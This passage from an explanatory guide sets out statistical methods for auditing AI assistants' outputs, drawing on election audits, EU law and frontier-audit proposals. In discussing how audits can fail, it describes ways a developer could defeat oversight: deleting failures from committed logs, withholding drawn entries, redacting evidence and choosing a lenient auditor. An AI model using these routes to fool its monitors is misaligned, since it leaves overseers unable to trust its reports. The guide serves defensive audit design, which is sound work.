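| The state compares the boards' readings with the machines' and draws more ballots if the evidence is too weak | The auditor compares the reviewers' verdicts with the screen's and draws more outputs if needed |
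| Counties later redact votes that could identify a voter | The auditor removes personal details before publishing any examples |

State officials choose which contests to audit by judgment rather than by dice roll. They consider how close each contest was and whether anyone has raised concerns about its accuracy. In an AI audit, someone would likewise have to choose which kinds of failure to look for.

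Lindeman and Stark explain that the randomness has to be public because observers can't check an official's "arbitrary" selection or a draw made by proprietary software. They prefer a physical source of randomness to which several people contribute, so that one honest participant is enough to defeat an attempt to rig the sample. According to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025), the 2025 public meeting used 20 ten-sided dice, one for each digit.

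### Checking the developer's own verdicts

Lindeman and Stark describe two kinds of risk-limiting audit. One is the *ballot-polling audit*, which uses only the votes in the sample, not the machines' records. At a 10% risk limit, it takes about 120 ballots on average if the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%.

A *comparison audit* checks the machine's reading of each drawn ballot against a person's. If they never differ, the audit can stop after

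**4.8 / m ballots**

where m is the winner's lead as a share of all ballots cast. With 52% against 48%, m is 4% and the audit needs only 120 ballots instead of 3,860. Each ballot on which the machine overstated the lead by one vote adds another 1.4/m.

Merced County in California tested this in 2011. Its voting system couldn't report how it had read individual ballots, so a doctoral student read images of all 7,120 with software he had written, and the auditors posted his results online before the draw. The lead in the race for mayor was 192 votes, or 2.7%. Four people each contributed two digits to the seed for the draw. The auditors pulled 198 ballots, and all of them matched the posted results.

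An AI developer that commits to its screen's verdicts could get the same advantage. Suppose it claims that fewer than 1% of outputs are failures, and its screen has flagged 0.2%. The claim can be false only if the screen missed failures amounting to at least 0.8% of all outputs. If that were so, a random sample of 288 outputs would have less than a 10% chance of containing no missed failure. The auditor can therefore accept the claim at a 10% risk limit after 288 reviews that turn up none. (The formula here is 2.3/m rather than 4.8/m, mostly because one misread ballot can change a lead by two votes.)

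An audit that ignored the screen would be less reliable. The auditor would need 230 outputs with no failures, and a system that fails 0.2% of the time has a 37% chance of producing at least one failure in that many. In the comparison audit, failures that the screen has already flagged don't count against the claim.

An AI audit can't fall back on a full count, as an election audit can, because nobody can read a million conversations. If the evidence stays too weak, the auditor can only draw more outputs or refuse to support the claim. A developer's log is also weaker evidence than paper ballots, because voters mark the ballots themselves but the developer's own software writes the log. This makes the log closer to a touchscreen voting machine. Lindeman and Stark say that auditors can't use risk-limiting methods on touchscreen machines that leave no paper. They also warn that a risk-limiting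 audit might be "mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has added, lost or altered ballots.

### Records that never reach the log

A fingerprint proves only that the log hasn't changed since the commitment. If the developer had removed 500 of the 1,000 failures before then, the log would be only 0.05% smaller and the failure rate would be halved, but every fingerprint would still match.

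Auditors can check for missing records by comparing independent counts. Colorado requires each county to keep its list of ballots independently of the voting system and to check that the number of machine records equals the number of ballots listed. An auditor of an AI system could similarly compare the number of log entries with billing records or server counts that a different team keeps. The two numbers would have to match almost exactly, because a discrepancy of 0.05% could mean that half the failures are missing from the log.

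Another option is to give each user a receipt with the reply's serial number and fingerprint. Users could then check that their replies are on the committed list, much as voters can check a paper record. The auditor can do the same by sending messages from ordinary accounts. If 300 such messages all appear in the log, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the missing share, which is far too loose to rule out a loss of 0.05%.

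The auditor should therefore send messages that are likely to cause failures. If 40 of them do, and the developer has been dropping half of all failures from the log at random, the chance that all 40 still appear is about one in a trillion. This test works only if the developer can't recognise the auditor's accounts and the provoked failures resemble the ones it might be dropping.

The rules should also remove any reward for withholding entries. If the auditor draws 2,000 entries, finds 2 failures and can't get 10 of the entries, the failure rate among the drawn entries could be anything from 0.1% to 0.6%. An auditor who reports the higher figure gives the developer a strong reason to find the missing entries.

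An AI assistant's log should keep both the model's replies and whatever the safety filters let through. An auditor who sees only the filtered replies, even all of them, can't tell a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one with a good filter. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes samples of online posts taken before moderation, which show what people upload, from samples taken afterwards, which show what other users see.

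### Privacy

People tell assistants about illnesses, debts and affairs, so reading even a small sample exposes somebody's private information. But a sample of 2,000 outputs from a million exposes only 0.2% of them, plus the earlier messages needed to understand each one. Reviewers can read them on machines that can't copy or send anything, and the auditor can publish numbers without transcripts.

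Someone who works for the auditor should also remove names and addresses first, because whoever redacts a conversation can remove evidence of a failure. For example, if an assistant gave out a stranger's home address, deleting the address would hide the failure. Replacing it with a label such as "address of a private person" would protect the stranger and keep the failure visible.

Asking permission from each user whose conversation is drawn can bias the measured failure rate. If 80% of users with sound outputs agreed but only 40% of those with failures did, the measured rate would be about half the true rate. Telling all users about the audit beforehand respects individual wishes less, but it avoids this bias unless people opt out or change what they write.

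Users may also delete conversations after the commitment. The developer can keep the fingerprint and publish the serial numbers of deleted entries just before the dice roll. That way, it can't wait to see which entries are picked and then claim that the awkward ones were deleted. Any entry that disappears after the roll should count as withheld.

In Europe, privacy is not a general bar to such work. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, requires yearly audits of the largest ones. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for those audits, requires the company to give the auditor all the data needed for the audit, including personal data.

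### Trade secrets and cost

Reviewers need the conversation and the reply, but not the model's weights or training data. They may sometimes need the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, for example to decide whether a false statement was deliberate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms. They suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

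They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This could work for background documents, but it is a poor way to review outputs, because the software that writes the summary determines what the reviewer sees. Secrecy is also a weak reason for withholding the failure rate, since a single percentage reveals very little about how a model works.

The number of outputs that auditors need to review hardly depends on the size of the log. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California by reading roughly 97 of 13.7 million ballots. Likewise, about 3,000 clean outputs support a limit of one in 1,000 whether the log holds a million entries or a billion. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or about three months' work for one person.

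A system that fails slightly less often than the limit allows needs far more reviews than one that almost never fails, just as an election audit needs far more ballots when the winner's share is 52% than when it is 60%. Computing fingerprints and rolling dice take almost no work by comparison. A small company might struggle more with the one-off work of building a complete log and a secure place to read it.

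### Systems that run on users' own devices

A model that runs on a phone may leave no central log for the developer to commit to. Each phone could keep its own log and upload only the fingerprints, and a public draw could then pick which entries to request from which phones. But the owners would have to agree, and those who refuse may well have different conversations from those who accept.

An auditor could instead recruit volunteers or run the same model on public chat data, which only roughly predicts real use. Neither method gives a probability sample of the outputs people receive. This objection largely stands, so an auditor of such a system should claim a failure rate only for the volunteers or the test prompts.

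### Who should draw the sample

In the lightest arrangement, the developer draws and judges the sample, and an outsider checks the procedure. This is cheap and exposes the fewest conversations, so it suits routine monthly figures. It also fits the Frontier Model Forum's view that outside assessments do not replace internal safety processes. If the seed is public, anyone can repeat the draw, so it hardly matters whose computer runs it. However, the developer still decides what goes into the log and employs the judges, so the outsider should rejudge a random part of the sample.

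In a second arrangement, an outsider draws the sample inside the developer's systems. The outsider can query the databases directly to find out what the log omits, set up a separate stratum for a language that looks suspicious, and draw again if the first result is puzzling. Of the three arrangements, this is the best for catching missing records. But it requires skilled staff and a lot of help from the developer, and if the developer also pays the outsider, the outsider has a reason to be less thorough.

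A public body could instead assign the auditor. The strongest evidence for this is the Gujarat experiment, in which factory auditors reported far more honestly after researchers assigned them at random and paid them from a central fund. A public body could also have the power to demand records and punish a company for omitting them. But there are few qualified auditors to assign, and many users would object to a state agency having access to their private conversations. One answer is to divide the work, as Colorado does in its election audits, where counties hold the ballots, the state draws the sample, and people nominated by rival parties read the selected ballots.

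The commitment and the public draw are worth having in all three cases because they take little effort and remove the easiest ways to cheat. If only the developer's engineers will use a figure, the first arrangement is enough. If a regulator or a court will rely on it, the second and third should be combined, so that a public body chooses an auditor who works inside the developer's systems.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

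The DSA's audit rules come close to giving an outsider this choice. Article 12 of the 2024 regulation requires the auditor to choose the size and method of any sample "without interference by the audited provider". The sample must represent the whole audit period and account for changes to the service and for groups such as children, and the auditor must justify the method in the report. The regulation's introductory notes also discuss chat functions built on language models and recommend combining methods such as examining logs and running tests in simulated environments.

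The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that ChatGPT had become a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The first audit period starts four months after the notification, and the auditor then has up to a year to finish, so the first report could arrive as late as about January 2028.

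Several features of these rules could keep that audit from producing a failure rate:

- Article 12 asks for a representative sample but doesn't require a random draw.
- OpenAI will select the auditor and sign the contract. It has to check that the auditor is independent, and the auditor has to attach the contract to the report.
- The auditor's criteria start from the benchmarks that OpenAI uses to monitor its own compliance.
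- The auditor has to test OpenAI's internal controls in every audit, but has to run further tests, including tests of the AI itself, only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary.
- The result is a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each legal duty.

The population to sample from is also uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function in the EU are only some of its users there. Much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine say there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but it is unclear whether regulators will agree. If they don't, an audit could cover answers with web links but omit conversations without them, such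 as a long one about suicide.

### Access for researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a separate route to data. According to guidance from the European Commission (2025), researchers who want non-public data must belong to a research institution, study the systemic risks named in the law or the measures against them, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The publication requirement is an unusual protection against developers suppressing unfavorable results. National regulators, not the companies, decide who qualifies.

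The route is slow. The European Commission reported that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. Most were about social media, though some of the research was about AI features. One team applied for data from TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received an answer on 19 February 2026. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven counts, including proof of the team's status as vetted researchers and of its independence from commercial interests.

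The Irish law firm Matheson explains that after approval, the regulator sends the company a reasoned request, the company can then ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation. The regulator can also withdraw access later.

Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using this access to investigate Google's AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch's own announcement says only that it has requested data, in part to study how the summaries affect traffic to other websites, which wouldn't require a sample of the summaries. So we don't yet know whether a regulator would order OpenAI to let a researcher draw a random sample of ChatGPT conversations. Researchers without vetted status can request data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but that wouldn't include other people's private chats.

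The EU's AI Act offers less certain support. Fortune (2026) reports that some people read the Act and its code of practice as implying a need for independent auditors, which is much weaker than a rule about who chooses the sample. The Act also requires a "conformity assessment" before a company markets a system for high-risk uses such as deciding on loans, but that is too early to sample real use.

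### Proposals for frontier audits

Most outside assessments of AI still rely on publicly available information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers grant more access, they usually do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public.

Published reports disclose little about these arrangements. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they disclosed various details, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Only three reports scored above zero on the last item, and all three came from developers. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, so a zero doesn't mean that an evaluator was compromised.

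In January 2026, Brundage, the former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits. The plan published alongside the launch proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, which is current best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they get more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the top two aren't yet feasible.

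A commitment to the log would be a modest step up this scale, because the auditor would no longer have to take the company's word that nobody had altered the log. Ruling out missing records is harder and belongs nearer the top.

Under the plan, standard terms of engagement would also stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving to or from industry jobs. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want an oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies, with powers such as revoking an auditor's accreditation.

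Two of their recommendations directly affect which outputs are audited. They want auditors to define their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked. This would go further than the DSA, which relies on the company's benchmarks. They also want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If the finding is a failure rate, a new model or a changed filter would be enough reason to commit to a new log and roll the dice again.

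## Report an audit and judge a published one

Even if an audit uses a well-drawn sample, readers can't interpret its failure rate unless they know how the auditor arrived at it. Most of that information fits on one page.

| What to disclose | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The population, with its dates and the unit counted | Which outputs the rate is about |
| The sampling frame | Whether the auditor could reach those outputs |
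| Exclusions, and how many outputs each one removed | How far the missing outputs could move the rate |
| Who picked the outputs, and by what rule | Whether the picker was looking for failures or avoiding them |
| Each output's chance of selection, or a statement that nobody knows it | Whether weighting can correct the rate |
| The numbers drawn, judged and set aside | Whether reviewers dropped the hard cases |
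| How often the judge misses failures and condemns sound outputs | How much of the rate comes from misjudging |
| The interval, and how the auditor calculated it | How much could be luck |
| Findings withheld, and who decided to withhold them | Whether the published rate is the best of several |

Most of these items are already standard in opinion research. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) sets rules for polls and for studies of published content, such as social media posts. Such studies closely resemble AI audits. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) requires researchers to say whether they used a probability sample and to describe any part of the population it couldn't reach. Without a probability sample, they may give a margin of error only if they explain the model behind it and how they checked its assumptions.

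AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists the 12 required items. One covers what any AI did in the research and at which steps people validated its work. The list requires researchers to report how well human coders agreed with each other, but an AI audit also needs to report whether they were right, since coders can agree and still be wrong. An AI audit also needs an item for unpublished findings. Without one, a developer that tested 27 variants could follow the list and mention only one.

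### What audit cards add and leave out

Staufer and colleagues designed the audit card to record the circumstances of an AI evaluation. It covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

The card's "selection process" is about choosing auditors. Its checklist has no item for how the auditors chose outputs or what chance each output had of being chosen, and it refers readers to other guidance for the details of each method. An auditor could therefore fill in the whole card without mentioning the sampling rule. The card is better at showing who had power over the audit. It also covers which changes would make the result out of date, which is a useful addition to the list above.

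Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports, and none answered that last question. The reports averaged 0.86 out of 2 across all parts of the card. Eighteen acknowledged limitations, mostly in general terms, but only seven described the auditors' access or resources, and only four mentioned any peer review or quality check before publication. Even the three that included something on selection and contracts mostly described the people hired to provide human comparison scores, not the auditors.

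*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger check, found similar gaps in about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a score. Where several organisations had published the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Intervals are often missing too. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* found that only 16% of 445 language-model benchmarks used statistical tests when comparing models.

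### How software errors can create a finding

Disclosing an audit's full design won't help if the software did something else. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe errors in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, run on two small open models. They edited the test questions to see whether scores changed only when the meaning did. Several of the errors produced believable numbers.

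| What a reader would have seen | What had happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 99% on a test of stereotyping, which looks very fair | The software treated the stereotyped sentence as the right answer, and the model nearly always preferred it |
| A low score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | The software couldn't extract an answer from 56% of the replies and counted them all as wrong |
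| Answers that stayed the same when the auditors changed the labels on the options | The new labels never reached the model |
| Toxicity verdicts that didn't change at all when the wording did | The software usually couldn't see the model's probability for either possible verdict, so it fell back on a default |

The researchers introduced the last error while fixing another. They found it only by looking at the raw probabilities, because the summary figures looked normal.

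They ask auditors to publish a log of such errors. Each entry would include what the wrong number looked like, how someone found the error, the fix, and how far the headline figure moved. The last part isn't always possible. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of failure, records whether each failure occurred separately from its effect on the score, because the effect sometimes can't be measured. An entry marked "effect unknown" is still worth publishing. (A case study of two models can't show how common these errors are.)

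Software can also introduce selection bias by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to judge job, loan and medical cases that differed only in the person's name. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the job applications, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the software had put the two groups' names on different applications. Those with Black names had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the other group. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of rewording shrank to 0.01 points.

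### Limits on the rate when selection is unknown

Suppose someone picks 100 outputs by hand from a log of 1,000, doesn't explain how, and finds 30 failures. Assume the judging is correct. Nobody has examined the other 900. If they are all sound, the log contains 30 failures, or 3%. If they are all failures, it contains 930, or 93%. These are the *worst-case bounds*, and the data alone can't narrow them. With x failures among n outputs examined from a log of N, the rate lies between

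**x/N and (x + N − n)/N**

The gap between the bounds equals the unexamined share of the log, which is 90% here. For 100 picks from a log of a million, it is 99.99%. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers but abandoned them because they are often very wide.

One believable assumption can narrow the range a lot. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced the same problem early in the pandemic, when only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test, most of them because they had symptoms or had met someone infected. They assumed that people who took a test were at least as likely to be infected as everyone else, so the overall infection rate couldn't exceed the rate among those tested. The same assumption about the 100 outputs gives a range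 of 3% to 30%.

This is reasonable if a critic or red-teamer picked the outputs. If the developer picked them to make a good impression, the opposite assumption is more believable, and the range becomes 30% to 93%. A reader who doesn't know who picked the outputs can't use either assumption.

### Working back from a published rate

To get from a range to an estimate, the reader has to assume a selection ratio, R. Rearranging the formula for R gives

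**true rate = q / (q + R(1 − q))**

where q is the published rate. Suppose an audit found failures in 45% of the outputs it examined.

| Assumed R | Implied true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 4% |
| 50 | 1.6% |

The same formula applies to both ends of the margin of error. If the 45% came from 100 outputs, the usual interval is 35% to 55%. With R at 5, that becomes about 10% to 20%, before allowing for any uncertainty about R.

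Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, derived a more general version that allows for missed infections. It reduces to the formula above when the test is perfect and few people take it. Stoye also found that because Manski and Molinari had assumed that 10% to 40% of negative test results were wrong, their upper limit could never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. Stoye instead assumed that tests catch 70% to 95% of infections, which doesn't rule out a low rate in advance. An auditor should likewise state what share of failures the judge catches, rather than guess what share of its passes are wrong.

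### Arguing for a plausible ratio

The best evidence about R is a random sample from the same log, assessed by the same judge. That sample also gives the failure rate directly, so R is then mainly useful for interpreting later batches picked in the same way.

If a screen picked the outputs, R can be calculated from its record. The screen in the verification-bias example flagged 60% of failures and 1.4% of sound outputs, so R was about 42. Ratios from other kinds of failure are much weaker evidence, since OpenAI's ratios for a single model ranged from about 65 to 1,500 across kinds of failure. If outputs passed through several stages, such as a complaint and then an editor, R is the product of the stages' ratios, and each ratio needs its own range.

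Sometimes it isn't clear whether the people who chose the outputs favoured failures or avoided them. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) describes a method by Aronow and Lee that can be used in this case, because it assumes only that every output's chance of selection lies between two limits. If the upper limit is five times the lower, a published rate of 45% could mean a true rate anywhere from 14% to 80%.

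Starting from the decision is often easier. Suppose a regulator would act on a failure rate above 5%. The odds for 45% are 0.818 and the odds for 5% are 0.053, so the true rate is above 5% only if R was below about 16. The regulator then only has to judge whether R was more likely above or below 16. If a critic published the worst results from thousands of attempts, R was very probably higher. If staff scrolled through a log and picked outputs by eye, it was probably lower.

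### When to give no rate

If the plausible values of R lead to opposite decisions, an auditor should say so and give no single rate. Manski and Molinari call point estimates misguided when the assumptions behind them aren't properly justified. The auditor also can't calculate a rate if the picker published only the failures and didn't count the outputs examined. In both cases the auditor can still report the failures.

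If a hand-picked batch has no failures, the formula gives a true rate of zero whatever R is, so the calculation should start from the upper limit instead. For 300 outputs with no failures, the rule of three gives a limit of 1%. If the picker was a tenth as likely to choose a failure as a sound output, the limit rises to about 9%.

### A report read line by line

This example is invented. An energy supplier hires a firm to audit the AI assistant that answers its customers' questions. A reply is a failure if it contains a false statement about prices, contracts or safety. The appendix to the firm's report gives these facts:

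- In June the assistant wrote 320,000 replies in web chat and 80,000 in the supplier's phone app. The log covered only web chat.
- A computer drew 1,500 web-chat replies with equal chances. Reviewers judged 1,460, found 22 failures and set aside 40 replies as too unclear.
- A specialist reread the 22 failures and agreed with every verdict. The reviewers also caught 45 of 50 known failures that the firm had mixed into their work.
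- Twelve of the judged replies were about gas leaks. None was a failure.
- Customers complained about 200 web-chat replies in June. Reviewers read them all and found 90 failures.
- The supplier paid for the audit, provided the log and removed two passages from the draft.

The summary has eight sentences.

> We drew 1,500 web-chat replies at random from the supplier's June log and judged 1,460 of them.

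Supported. The sentence gives the frame, the method and both counts.

> The assistant gives customers false information 1.5% of the time.

This claim is too strong. The 1.5% is 22 out of 1,460, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 2.3%, and it applies only to web chat in June. The 40 unclear replies matter more than the interval, because if all were failures, the rate in the sample would be 62 out of 1,500, or 4.1%. A better version is: "We found false information in 1.5% of the June web-chat replies we could judge (95% interval 0.9% to 2.3%). Counting every unclear reply as false would raise this to 4.1%."

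> Our reviewers rarely miss a failure.

The firm's claim is too strong because its reviewers missed 5 of the 50 known failures. If real failures are about as easy to spot as the known ones, the true failure rate is closer to 1.7%. The firm should write: "Our reviewers caught 45 of 50 known failures, so the true rate is probably slightly higher than our estimate."

> Almost half of the replies that customers complained about were false.

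Supported, because the reviewers read all 200.

> This suggests that the problem is much bigger than our random sample shows.

The claim is not supported. At 1.5%, about 4,800 of the 320,000 web-chat replies were failures. Customers complained about 90 of those, or 1.9%, and about 110 of the roughly 315,000 sound replies, or 0.035%. That is a selection ratio of about 53, which fully accounts for the gap between 1.5% and 45%. Together, the two figures support the more useful claim that customers complained about only around 2% of the false replies.

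> The assistant does not give dangerous advice about gas leaks.

The sample doesn't support the claim. Even if the assistant gave dangerous advice in 22% of replies about gas leaks, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in 12 replies. The firm should write: "We found no dangerous advice in 12 replies about gas leaks, but 12 replies are too few to show that such advice is rare." It could then test several hundred questions about gas leaks.

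> The supplier had no influence on our findings.

The claim is not supported. The firm could write: "The supplier paid for this audit, provided the log and removed two passages from our draft. We did not check the log against an independent count." The firm should also say whether either passage contained a finding.

> Customers can rely on the assistant.

This claim is not supported. The firm never said what failure rate would be acceptable, and it audited none of the replies from the phone app, which produced a fifth of the total. Even if the web-chat figure is exactly right, the failure rate across both could be anywhere from 1.2% to about 21%. The firm should replace the sentence with "We have no estimate for the phone app."
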